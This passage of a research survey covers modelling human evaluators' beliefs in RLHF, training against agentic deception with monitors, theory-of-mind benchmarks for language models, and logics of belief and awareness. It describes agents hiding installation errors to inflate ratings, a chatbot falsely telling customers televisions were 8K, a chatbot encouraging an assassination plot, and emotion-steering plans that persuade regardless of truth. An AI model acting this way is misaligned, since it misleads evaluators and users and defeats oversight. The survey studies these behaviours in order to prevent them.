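If a policy looks better to the human than the best policy but is actually worse, its apparent value must exceed its actual value by more than the best policy's does. The human must therefore either overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

### What the right belief model can recover

Suppose the learning program knew exactly what the human believed after each log. It could then work backwards from the ratings to the true returns, as far as the ratings determine them. Write **B** for a table of the human's beliefs with a row for each observation and a column for each history, so that **B**G lists the judged returns. By Lang and colleagues' theorem, a return function $\tilde G$ leads to the same choices as the true one exactly when

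$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad \mathbf{B}G'=0,$$

where c is a constant and $G'$ is itself a sum of rewards for states. The constant is harmless, because it doesn't change which policy is best. The set of possible $G'$ is the *ambiguity*, the part of the return function on which the human's choices give no information.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors. The true return is 11 in both cases. A human who thinks the two cases equally likely would give the same ratings if success were worth 111 with the command and −89 without it, because the average would still be 11. A program that inferred those values would train the agent to add the command every time, even though its model of the human's beliefs was perfect.

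In another example, knowing the human's beliefs does make it possible to recover the returns from the human's ratings. An agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy. A successful NumPy install leaves no message by default, so a log with no message about NumPy may mean that the install succeeded or that the agent never tried it. Other logs have only one explanation each, and the human's ratings of them are enough to work out what stopping after Python is worth. If stopping is worth 1, and the human believes there is a 10% chance that a log with no NumPy message means success, then a rating of 1.5 for that log implies that success is worth 6, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5.

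The program needs that 10% figure to infer the returns correctly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the belief model cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred returns, but the constant of proportionality can be large. The program needs a more precise estimate of the human's probability for an outcome when the human thinks that outcome is less likely. In this example, the program would infer that success was worth 3.5 instead of 6 if it assumed 20%, and 11 if it assumed 5%.

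Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four settings of these two examples, using a simulated human with programmed beliefs. Ordinary RLHF didn't learn the best policy in any of them. The version that used the beliefs learned it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the ambiguity led the agent to hide errors. The tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how to find out what a real person believes.

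### From beliefs about histories to beliefs about features

Nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a computer or a kitchen. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a belief as a list of *features*, properties the human cares about, with a number for how strongly each seems to be present. For a history ξ, the vector $\lambda(\xi)$ lists the features it really has. For an observation o, $\epsilon(o)$ lists the features the human thinks are there. If w lists how much the human values each feature, then

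$$G(\xi)=\lambda(\xi)\cdot w,\qquad G_O(o)=\epsilon(o)\cdot w.$$

The human's rating, $G_O$, can come from someone who sees everything but misunderstands it, or from someone who sees only part. In an early OpenAI experiment, evaluators watching a video thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A program that modeled this mistake could interpret their praise as approval of grasping the ball.

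One example is a person who rates code, valuing working code at 4 and a security hole at −5. If they miss the hole in a working program, they rate it 4. If they miss every hole, their ratings contain no information about how bad holes are, and a learning algorithm may end up rewarding holes. But if they notice the hole in another working program and rate that program −1, the algorithm can infer that a hole lowers a program's value by 5, and that the program rated 4 is also worth −1.

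Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. A sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features the human believes they see in what they rate. To meet this condition, the human must catch some security holes, but not all of them. The condition fails for AI behaviour that people never understand well enough to object to, however much feedback they give.

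### A stand-in for the human's beliefs

The method still needs a list of the human's features and of what the human believes about each observation. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has either, so they relax the requirement. One model *covers* another if it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the other can. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the true one, a program can use it to infer the correct returns without knowing the true model.

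These two requirements conflict. A model with more features is more likely to cover the true one, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, seen from below, so that the human can't tell the upper row from the lower. A model that assumes mirror images have equal value is complete, but one that lets a press in the upper row differ in value from its mirror image in the lower row can't be, because the human's ratings never distinguish the two. Prior knowledge of the human's values removes the ambiguity, but those values are what the program was meant to learn.

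For practical use, they suggest taking the features from a large language model. Its internal activations on a full history would serve as $\lambda$, in the hope that a linear function can translate them into the human's own concepts. Research on interpreting such models gives some support for this. To get $\epsilon$, a designer needs activations that reflect what the human believes, and they suggest three sources:

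- The same model, shown only what the human saw.
- The same model, told to think like a typical human evaluator or trained further to do so.
- An earlier version of the model from partway through training, which might miss the same things a person misses.

The program would fit w to the human's ratings using $\epsilon$, and then apply it to $\lambda$ to score the full history.

Showing the reward model only what the human saw is the most convincing of these, and the easiest to try. It differs from ordinary RLHF only in what the reward model reads during training. It works if the human's mistakes come entirely from missing information, because the reward model lacks the same information. It doesn't help with the security hole, which is in plain view and would be noticed by a capable model.

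Telling the model to think like a person may change its answers without changing its activations. Lang and Forré point to research in which a model's activations sometimes indicated that a statement was false even as the model asserted it. An earlier version of the model would make mistakes, but not necessarily the ones a person would make. It may also arrange its activations differently, which is a problem because the method needs one translation that works for both $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to others.

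### Changing what the evaluator sees

Experiments on language models have mostly tried to give the evaluator a better view instead of modelling the existing one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on purchases such as televisions. Only the chatbot could see each product's details. A larger language model played the customer and rated the chatbot. When it did so straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

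This is deceptive inflation in a setting that Lang and colleagues' model leaves out, since they assume that an AI can influence what the human sees only by changing the state, not by describing it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people who compare unfinished behaviours partly by what they expect to happen next, and a persuasive chatbot can influence those expectations too.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to simulate what happens after the purchase and show the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Satisfaction and the value of the purchases then rose together, and both also improved in a study with human participants. But the evaluator learns only about consequences that appear in the simulation. It can show a customer discovering that a television isn't 8K,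 but it may miss a security hole that goes unnoticed for years.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They train a second model, a *monitor*, to read the agent's full history and point out deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation. The monitor gains a point for a correct accusation and loses a point for a false accusation or a missed deception. The agent receives a penalty when the verifier confirms deception. In the CUDA example, hiding a failure raises the agent's rating from −4 to −2, so if the monitor always caught the deception, a penalty above 2 would make reporting the failure the better choice.

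With a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent provably has no incentive to deceive at any equilibrium of this game. The result still holds when the verifier makes errors, provided the average score for any accusation is off by less than half a point and the penalty is large enough. In tests on three kinds of task with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the best alternative on role-playing tasks. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% on search questions and 39.8% on online shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. These models are small by current standards. The alternatives were other training and monitoring methods, so the results don't show how a belief model would have done.

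Both remedies supply information that the evaluator lacked. Where this is possible, it is simpler than modelling the evaluator's beliefs. Belief models would be most useful where a person could read the entire history and still misjudge it. The only proposed stand-ins for such a person are the adapted and the earlier language models. Researchers could test these on code with planted security holes by comparing the holes that people miss with those the stand-in misses.

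## Language models and explicit belief tracking

A language model can stand in for a person only if it can work out what that person would believe. It learns to predict text, much of which is about people who know different things, without being given an observation function or an accessibility relation. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest models now often pass tests based on short stories like the moved cup. Researchers still use formal models to compute the answers to test questions, to limit the language model's input to what a character knows, and to check or take over part of its reasoning.

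### Test questions with computed answers

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that larger language models did better on standard false-belief tests. But researchers had discussed those tests widely, so the models' training data might have included them. In *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) instead generated new problems and had a program compute the answers with dynamic epistemic logic, the kind of logic that Pepper used.

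Many of the problems are variants of an old puzzle. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. At first there are four possible worlds: both are muddy, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which eliminates the last world. Both then say they don't know whether they are muddy. If only Alice were muddy, she would have seen that Bob was clean and known that she was muddy, so her answer eliminates that world. Bob's answer likewise eliminates the world where only he is muddy, so both now know that they are muddy.

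Sileo and Lernould made 400 true-or-false questions for each of four settings, varying the people, the announcements and what each person could see. Two language researchers averaged 94% on a sample. Accuracy did not clearly improve with size among GPT-3 models, and GPT-4 got 14 out of 20 questions right. In one question it got wrong, someone announces that not everyone's forehead is muddy, and the question is whether Robert can now know whether everyone's is. He can, because he has just been told that not everyone's is. GPT-4 answered no because it addressed whether Robert could know about his own forehead.

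Computing the answers doesn't stop models from using shortcuts. Sileo and Lernould trained a much smaller model on such problems, and it reached 83% accuracy. They assumed that the questions it answered confidently contained cues that gave away the answer. Their logic also covers only knowledge, not belief, so it can't be used to generate a story like the moved cup.

### Showing the model only part of the story

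*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to select the events a character knows about, as a filtered belief record does. Its method, SimToM, first asks the model for those events, then gives it only those events and the question in a second prompt. In the moved-cup story, the first step should remove R's action, leaving the cupboard as the cup's last known place.

They tested this on two collections of false-belief stories, BigToM and ToMi. The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions answered correctly:

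| Model and test | Question alone | Told to reason step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BigToM | 41.0 | 56.3 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4, BigToM | 89.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5, ToMi | 67.3 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4, ToMi | 25.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 |

GPT-4 did no better with the two-step method than with step-by-step reasoning on BigToM, where it already did well. Filtering was the weak step for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy rose to 96% on both tests when people did the filtering instead. Putting both steps into one prompt removed most of the benefit on BigToM and all of it on ToMi.

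SimToM works by hiding information, so it suits stories whose narrator reveals everything. Wilf and colleagues also tried 30 questions about real situations, where the model had to infer what someone was thinking. It sometimes inferred something useful but often made things up.

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymbolicToM, a program that tracks beliefs outside the language model. It reads a story one sentence at a time and updates a graph of the true state. It also works out who witnessed each event and updates the graphs of those people's beliefs, including their beliefs about one another. To answer "Where does G think H will look for the cup?", it selects the graph of what G thinks H believes. It then gives the language model only the sentences that graph is based on and asks, "Where is the cup?" This raised GPT-3's accuracy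 on ToMi by 38 percentage points to 92%. The number of graphs grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, as it did for separate records, and the main tests stopped at depth two.

The program crudely assumes that anyone in a room knows everything the true graph contains about that room. Taken literally, this means that H learns where the cup is on walking back into the kitchen, even though the drawer is shut. The program would then predict that H goes to the drawer. An observation function that requires the drawer to be open avoids this mistake.

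### Checking the reasoning or running it as a program

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, check the steps of a model's reasoning, because bad reasoning can produce a correct answer. They generated 20,000 problems and used dynamic epistemic logic to compute the relevant belief after every sentence. GPT-4o-mini solved the same problems step by step, and they labelled each step right or wrong by comparing it with the computed beliefs. They then trained a second language model, the *verifier*, to predict these labels. To answer a new question, a small model writes up to 1,024 solutions, and the verifier's scores determine which answer to use.

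On Hi-ToM, a test with beliefs up to fourth order, this method raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters from 47.4% to 81.0%, and that of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters from 75.1% to 84.5%. Choosing the most common answer did not help, so the gain came from the verifier. But these figures use whichever of four ways of combining the step scores worked best, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance.

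The verifier's training problems also came from the same generator as the test, and that generator has its own conventions, such as having a listener believe a speaker if the listener left the room before the speaker did. On Kosinski's hand-written stories, the same Qwen model improved only from 84.4% to 89.4%.

A language model can also write the formal model and leave the inference to another program. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, LIRAS. A language model turns written instructions into a program that describes what actions do and what the agent might want or believe. It also translates pictures of the agent's movements into states and actions. A Bayesian program then infers the agent's goals and beliefs from those actions.

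Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on 78 scenes from the food-truck study, 47 of an astronaut crossing alien terrain and 110 of players collecting keys in mazes. Some mazes appeared several times with different rules, such as whether a key opens one door or every door of its colour, so a system had to use the text as well as the pictures. LIRAS matched people's judgements better than OpenAI's o3 in every set, although it used a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. LIRAS did worse when the language model wrote the same program but estimated the probabilities itself. These scores measure only agreement with human observers.

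### Whether outside tracking still helps

On older tests, language models now do well enough by reasoning step by step that outside tracking has little to add. Yi and colleagues therefore used three harder ones. In their system, a language model translates a story into a starting state and a list of actions. An ordinary program checks whether each action is possible, carries it out and returns the resulting states to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model from 2025, scored as follows:

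| Test | Step-by-step reasoning | With the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Household actions, all questions | 69.4% | 90.9% |
| Household actions, belief questions | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Several people acting and talking, all questions | 58.6% | 88.6% |
| Several people acting and talking, belief questions | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Group conversations | 40.5% | 79.3% |

Tracking still helped a strong model, but only with some kinds of questions. In the household stories, the whole gain came from questions about what someone wanted. The model could already answer the belief questions without it.

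Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly measure how well a model translates a story and tracks its state, with belief reasoning playing a smaller part. That conclusion depends on what counts as belief reasoning, since their tracker records what each character has seen and heard, which is much of what an observation function does. Even with the tracker, GPT-4o made mistakes, and in 27 of the 40 they examined, it had reasoned badly from a correct record.

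Smaller models often fail to use a correct record of someone's beliefs when predicting what that person will do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On one test, Llama 3.1 correctly identified what a character knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9%. Similarly, R might know that H thinks the cup is in the cupboard and still expect H to go to the drawer. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%.

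A test about how mental states change over time was harder. Even when Saxena and colleagues gave the models tables of the characters' correct mental states, the best of the three scored only 42.2%, compared with 35.7% without the tables. Prompts in the style of SimToM and SymbolicToM also produced modest gains at best. For example, SymbolicToM-style prompts raised Llama's score on Hi-ToM from 41.4% to 47.5%.

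### Acting on what others know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) tests whether more capable models can act on what others know. In each task, two or more agents share a simulated house. Each has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs on, but only another can reach it. Juneja and colleagues score whether the agents reach the physical goal, and afterwards ask them what the others know. They accept a task only after checking that agents can complete it when every agent has all the information.

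Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, tried each task three times. On the hard set, no model completed any task on all three attempts. On an average attempt, they completed about 5% of the tasks but answered 45% of the questions about knowledge correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often identify what their partners know without being able to use that information reliably.

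The standard set doesn't show the same gap. On average, the seven models completed about 19% of the tasks and answered about 19% of the questions correctly. The two Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions, with Gemini-Flash completing 42.5% of the tasks and answering 27.5% of the questions correctly. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that current models had failed, which probably explains some of the gap on the hard set. The low success rates on that set still show that coordination is difficult for these models, though newer models may do better.

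Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In one, an agent knew which cabinet to use but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. To prevent this, an agent needs both a record of who knows what and a way to decide whom to tell and when, such as Pepper's queries or a planner that checks each step from the viewpoint of whoever has to take it. The agents in these tests had no such planner, so the results don't show how much one would help.

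### Ability or familiarity with the test

A model that passes a false-belief test may be tracking beliefs, or it may have learned how such stories usually go. Sclar and colleagues found clear evidence of the second in models trained on the test itself. A version of GPT-3 trained on the ToMi test scored 98.5% on it, but 51%, 68% and 32% on three new story structures made from the same kinds of events. GPT-4, without this training, scored 58%, 62% and 97% on the new stories, and 100% on all three with SymbolicToM.

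A model that learns a test's form can also learn to ignore common sense. In one ToMi story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object from a basket to another container. The official answer is that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. 80% of people agreed when the object was a hat moved to a box, but only 20% agreed when it was an apple moved to a pantry, probably because the others assumed that the pantry was in the kitchen with Ethan. A model trained on ToMi learns to answer "basket" in both cases.

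*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence of a more general ability. It tested 41 models on 192 passages written for a 2023 study, which the models were less likely to have seen, though some of the models are newer than the passages. In each passage, someone moves an object while its owner is either present or away. Fourteen models reliably took this difference into account. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. However, the average model scored only 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and all 41 are small or old by current standards.

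A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes studies that found representations of story characters' beliefs in language models' internal activity. Altering this activity changed how well the models identified false beliefs, which suggests that the models use these representations to answer. The survey also cites studies in which simple changes to the stories made models fail.

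*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) supports a position between the two. In two models, it traces success on false-belief stories to a general mechanism for tracking divergence, such as the difference between where an object is and where someone thinks it is. It describes the mechanisms as "neither rote nor richly adapted" to reasoning about other minds. The study used only three story templates and first-order beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the same mechanism could track what the guest thinks H believes.

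High scores alone can't settle the dispute. Sileo and Lernould point out that a logic program answers all their questions correctly, yet people might hesitate to say that it has a theory of mind. A robot's designer needs to know whether R will still predict H correctly in a kitchen unlike the test stories. Tests for this must vary the structure of the stories as well as the names and objects, and score R's actions as well as its answers.

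## What the models leave out

A model can get every version of the moved-cup example right and still mispredict H. Most systems so far assume that H reasons flawlessly, has all of R's concepts, knows which person in the model they are, has no feelings about the cup, and keeps R's viewpoint in mind. Real people do not fit these assumptions, and researchers have proposed formal corrections for most of the mismatches.

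### Beliefs nobody has worked out

Suppose R has put the cup in a cupboard with a combination lock and left H a note saying that the code is the smaller prime factor of 8,633. Since 8,633 = 89 × 97 in every possible world, the code is 89 in every world that fits the note. By the possible-worlds definition, H therefore believes that the code is 89, and R predicts that H will open the lock at once. A real H would have to factor 8,633 first, probably with a calculator.

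Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. H believes everything that follows from H's beliefs, including every theorem, since a theorem is true in every world. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the agents in such models as perfect reasoners and points out that they also automatically combine any two beliefs into one. Ying and colleagues' probability thresholds don't help either, because the code follows from a single belief.

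An early repair, *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984), replaces worlds with *situations*, where a statement can be true, false, both or neither. H *explicitly* believes whatever is true in all the situations H considers possible. Let p be "the dishwasher is running" and q be "the cup is in the dishwasher". Suppose H believes p and "if p then q", which in this logic means ¬p ∨ q. In a situation where p is both true and false, p holds, and ¬p ∨ q holds because ¬p does, even if q isn't true. H can therefore have both beliefs without believing q. H also needn't believe p ∨ ¬p, which isn't true in a situation where p is neither true nor false. The logic supports weaker inferences, but a program can quickly check whether one explicit belief follows from another, provided both are in a standard form.

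The price is a strange account of why H fails. By the same argument, H must believe

$$q\vee(p\wedge\neg p),$$

which means that the cup is in the dishwasher or the dishwasher is both running and not running. Someone who hasn't put two facts together is not usually considering that possibility. H's explicit beliefs also still combine automatically, as *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) notes.

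Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Levesque's logic to several agents with beliefs about beliefs. They also proposed a more flexible alternative, in which H has a set of formulas at each world that H is *aware* of. Explicit knowledge is then

$$K_H\varphi\ \leftrightarrow\ L_H\varphi\wedge A_H\varphi,$$

where $L_H$ is knowledge in the old possible-worlds sense and $A_H\varphi$ says that φ is in H's set. If the modeller leaves "the code is 89" out of the set, H no longer explicitly knows it. The set can contain anything. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, suggests one that contains φ ∧ ψ but not ψ ∧ φ, to model someone whose awareness of search results depends on their order.

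With this much freedom, the modeller has to specify what H has and hasn't worked out, which is what R wanted the logic to predict. A simpler rule makes H aware of a formula whenever H is aware of every basic statement in it. But then H is logically omniscient about every subject H can think about, so H again knows the code. A more recent awareness logic, *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), avoids this omniscience but keeps another idealisation, that anyone who explicitly knows something also explicitly knows that they know it.

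Fagin and Halpern also describe people who think in separate *frames of mind*, each with its own set of worlds. When planning a party, H believes it is on Friday. When dealing with the plumber, H believes the water will be off on Friday. H never combines these beliefs, so H doesn't conclude that the party will have no water. H still reasons perfectly within each frame.

Kurt Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics* (published as a book in 1986), represents H's beliefs with a list of basic beliefs and H's own inference rules. H believes whatever the rules can derive from the list. H misses some consequences when the rules are incomplete, but the model agrees with the possible-worlds model when they are complete. The thesis also lets R reason about what H doesn't know by limiting the information available to H. Braüner's proof for the moved cup needed a premise that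 limits H's information in this way.

However, R has to know H's rules, and the model ignores the effort of applying them. An H who can do long division can find the code by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), reaching 89 on the 24th try. Because the answer follows from H's rules, the model treats H as believing it from the start.

Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four approaches: lists of believed sentences, awareness, algorithms that compute what an agent knows, and "impossible" worlds where logic or arithmetic fails. All four can describe the same states of knowledge in some settings, but not once the model includes probabilities. Suppose H is 60% sure that the code is 89 and 40% sure that it is 83. A modeller can give 40% probability to an impossible world where 83 divides 8,633, but an awareness set can only include or exclude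 the sentence "83 divides 8,633". R would benefit most from predicting how long H will need at the lock. Counting the steps in H's derivation would give a rough estimate, but none of the definitions of belief above provides one.

### Concepts H doesn't have

Suppose R's sensors detect that the cup's glaze is leaching lead. H has never heard of lead in glazes and pours some tea. Schipper distinguishes this lack of conception from a lack of information. If H only lacked information about whether this cup was safe, H might ask or take another one.

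A possible-worlds model with one shared set of predicates can't represent the difference between being undecided about a statement and being unaware of it. The statement "the glaze is leaching lead" is true or false at every world, so H believes it, disbelieves it or is undecided. Standard models of knowledge also assume *negative introspection*, which means that people who don't know something know that they don't. The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini define being aware of a statement as either knowing it or knowing that one doesn't know it, so negative introspection makes everyone aware of every statement.

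Dropping negative introspection isn't enough, as Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Rustichini showed in 1998. Let U(E) be the event that H is unaware of E, and Ω the set of all states. They assume that someone unaware of E doesn't know E and doesn't know that they don't know it, that nobody knows they are unaware of a particular E, and that someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. Then

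$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq\neg K\neg K(U(E))=\neg K\neg\varnothing=\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing.$$

The last step uses the fact that if something is true in every state, H knows it. H is therefore aware of everything in every state.

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper avoided this in 2006 by using several state spaces, ordered by how much they can express. Let c be "the cup is in the drawer" and l "the glaze is leaching lead":

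```
               {c, l}
             four states
             /         \
          {c}           {l}
      two states     two states
             \         /
                 { }
              one state
```

Dropping a concept maps each state to one in a poorer space. In the actual state, c and l are both true. R considers only that state possible, while H considers only the state in {c} where c is true. The event "the glaze is leaching lead" contains states from {c, l} and {l}, and so does its negation, but neither contains a state from {c}. The statement therefore has no truth value in H's space, so H can't wonder about it. The proof above fails because the negation of an event no longer contains every state outside the event.

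To take H's perspective, R moves down to {c}. H's model of R is also confined to {c}, so H can't suspect R of knowing something about lead. An awareness set can express the same facts, as Schipper points out, but it is an outside analyst's description of H, whereas the states in {c} describe the kitchen in terms H could use.

Schipper's main example, from the 2006 work, shows how unawareness affects two people who model each other. A share in a firm is worth $100. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would reduce this by $20, and a potential buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, and each knows that the other hasn't thought of theirs. The buyer offers $100. The owner thinks the share is worth either $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks it is worth either $100 or $120, so both are happy to trade. Yet each wrongly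 expects the other to be indifferent, because each thinks the other values the share at exactly $100.

Each basic statement can be true, false or missing, so n statements produce 3ⁿ states across all the spaces, compared with 2ⁿ in a single space. For ten statements, that is 59,049 states instead of 1,024. R can also only build spaces that use its own concepts. If H avoids the cup for a reason R has no concept of, R can't represent that reason and is in the same position as the buyer.

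### "I am the one making a mess"

R's software calls H "User 2". R announces, "User 2 is spilling sugar." H doesn't know who User 2 is, and follows the trail of sugar around the kitchen to find out. If R's model treats "User 2" and "H" as two labels for one person, then in the model H believes that H is spilling sugar, so R wrongly predicts that H will stop and check the bag.

R could treat "User 2" the way it treated "the prize", as a description that picks out different people in different worlds. H would then lack the belief that User 2 is H. But "H" is also a name. Someone who had forgotten their own name could read "H is spilling sugar" and keep looking for H. To stop, H needs the thought "I am spilling sugar."

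The philosopher John Perry described such a case in 1979. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised he was the one making a mess. That same year, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They have already ruled out every possible world but the actual one, so they can't be missing knowledge about which world is actual.

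Lewis's solution was to make each alternative a pair: a world and a person one might be in it. Let w be the world where H and a guest, G, both carry bags of sugar, and H's bag is torn. While H is following the trail, H's arrows from (w, H) lead to

$$(w,H)\quad\text{and}\quad(w,G).$$

"Someone is spilling sugar" is true at both pairs, but "I am spilling sugar" is true only at the first. When H notices the torn bag, H rules out the second pair but still considers the world w possible.

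In the early 1990s, Adam Grove and Halpern developed logics that separate agents from their names. An agent can have several names or none, a group can share one, and who "I" refers to can depend on who uses it. The truth of a formula then depends on an agent as well as a world. Braüner's proofs also use formulas whose truth depends on a person, and evaluating formulas at pairs of an agent and a world adds the alternatives that person is considering.

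With m agents, there can be m times as many world-agent pairs as worlds. R also can't copy H's sentences into its own record. When H says, "I'm spilling sugar," R has to store it as a statement about H. In most kitchens, people know who they are, so R can do without the pairs, but it needs them when it refers to people by labels those people haven't learned.

### What the cup means to H

Suppose R breaks the cup while H is out. The belief models make the same prediction about where H will look for it whether the cup was cheap or a keepsake. A reward function can represent how much H wanted the cup, but R can't tell from it whether H will be angry or sad.

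Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, represent an emotion as a combination of four judgements about a situation, following a 1996 theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman. Some of their combinations are:

| Emotion | Importance | Attainability of the goal | Who or what is responsible | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | high | low | another person | high |
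| Frustration | high | low | the environment | high |
| Sadness | high | low | the environment | low |
| Guilt | high | high | oneself | high |

Responsibility has four possible values and each of the other three judgements has three, which gives 108 states, 16 of which have names. Rules describe how an action changes these judgements. A new kind of rule, "g forbids to cause f", means that if g holds now, f must not hold at the next step, whatever anyone does. A program searches for actions that lead from one emotional state to another without breaking the rules.

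Brännström and Nieves compare two sets of rules. The *hedonic* rules aim to increase positive emotion and reduce negative emotion, while the *utilitarian* rules allow unpleasant emotions that may be useful later. For each set, the program looked for a six-step plan between every pair of the 16 emotions, and the 512 searches took an average of 0.012 seconds each. Under the hedonic rules, it found plans to reach hope, joy, relief, liking, pride and guilt from every starting emotion, but none to reach anger, frustration or shame. Guilt is included, despite being unpleasant, because the rules count an emotion as positive whenever attainability is at least as high as importance.

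The written hedonic rules also differ from the program's. When importance is high, the written rules forbid every value of attainability at the next step, so no next state is possible. The proof that the rules keep emotions positive relies on this. In the program, importance can be high at the next step only if attainability is high now, which does keep the balance positive.

The model represents the structure of an emotion but not its object, because "another person" doesn't identify a particular person. If H wrongly believes that G broke the cup, H will be angry with G, but the model gives the same state as if H were angry with R. To distinguish the two cases, R would also need a record of H's beliefs. The model also leaves out probabilities and differences between people, and its tests involved no human users. Brännström and Nieves acknowledge these limits.

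The rules restrict what H may feel but don't require H's reasons to be true. One of the program's plans for turning anger into liking first lowers the person's sense of control, then makes the matter seem less important to them. R could follow this plan by persuading H that the cup was never worth much, whether or not that is true.

Brännström and Nieves apply their rules to part of a real conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a man who was planning an assassination. All three of the chatbot's replies satisfy the hedonic rules, and in the model, the man moves from anger to joy over the exchange. All six turns, including the man's own, violate the utilitarian rules, so those rules don't single out the chatbot's encouragement either.

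### People who forget what others can see

Many of the earlier models assume that H keeps track of what R knows. In 2003, the psychologists Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr tested whether adults do this with another person. Participants hid an object in a bag, so they knew that the other person, the director, didn't know what it was. The director then asked them to move objects around a grid. Sometimes the director's words fitted the hidden object better than the visible one the director meant. Participants often took the director to mean the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag. This happened even when they believed the director was mistaken about what was in it.

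Suppose two cups are on the table, and H has an even smaller one in a bag that R has never seen into. R asks for "the small cup". H knows that R can't mean the one in the bag, but may reach for it anyway. A simple repair is to let H use the shared view with probability u and H's own view otherwise:

$$P(H\text{ takes }x)=u\,P(x\mid\text{shared view})+(1-u)\,P(x\mid H\text{'s own view}).$$

If u is 0.7, H takes the wrong cup 30% of the time, and a plan with three such instructions works only about 34% of the time (0.7³ = 0.343). A planner that assumed H always tracks R's view would expect the plan to succeed every time. R can avoid these errors by describing objects in a way that works from either view, such as "the blue cup next to the kettle".

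But u probably varies with the situation. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps, the first of which is deciding whether to use it and how deeply. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that existing AI models describe how to reason about other minds, but mostly not when to do so. In Gurney's causal model, particular conditions trigger this reasoning. The model covers conflicts, so R would need an equivalent for everyday requests.

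### Do people infer hidden states at all?

The repairs so far add detail to R's model of H's mind. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that robotics relies too much on such models. When someone in a hallway raises a hand and moves it from side to side, the usual account is that you infer that the person means to greet you and then wave back. Jung draws on research into how people make their actions understandable to one another, and argues that the movement becomes a greeting when someone responds to it as one.

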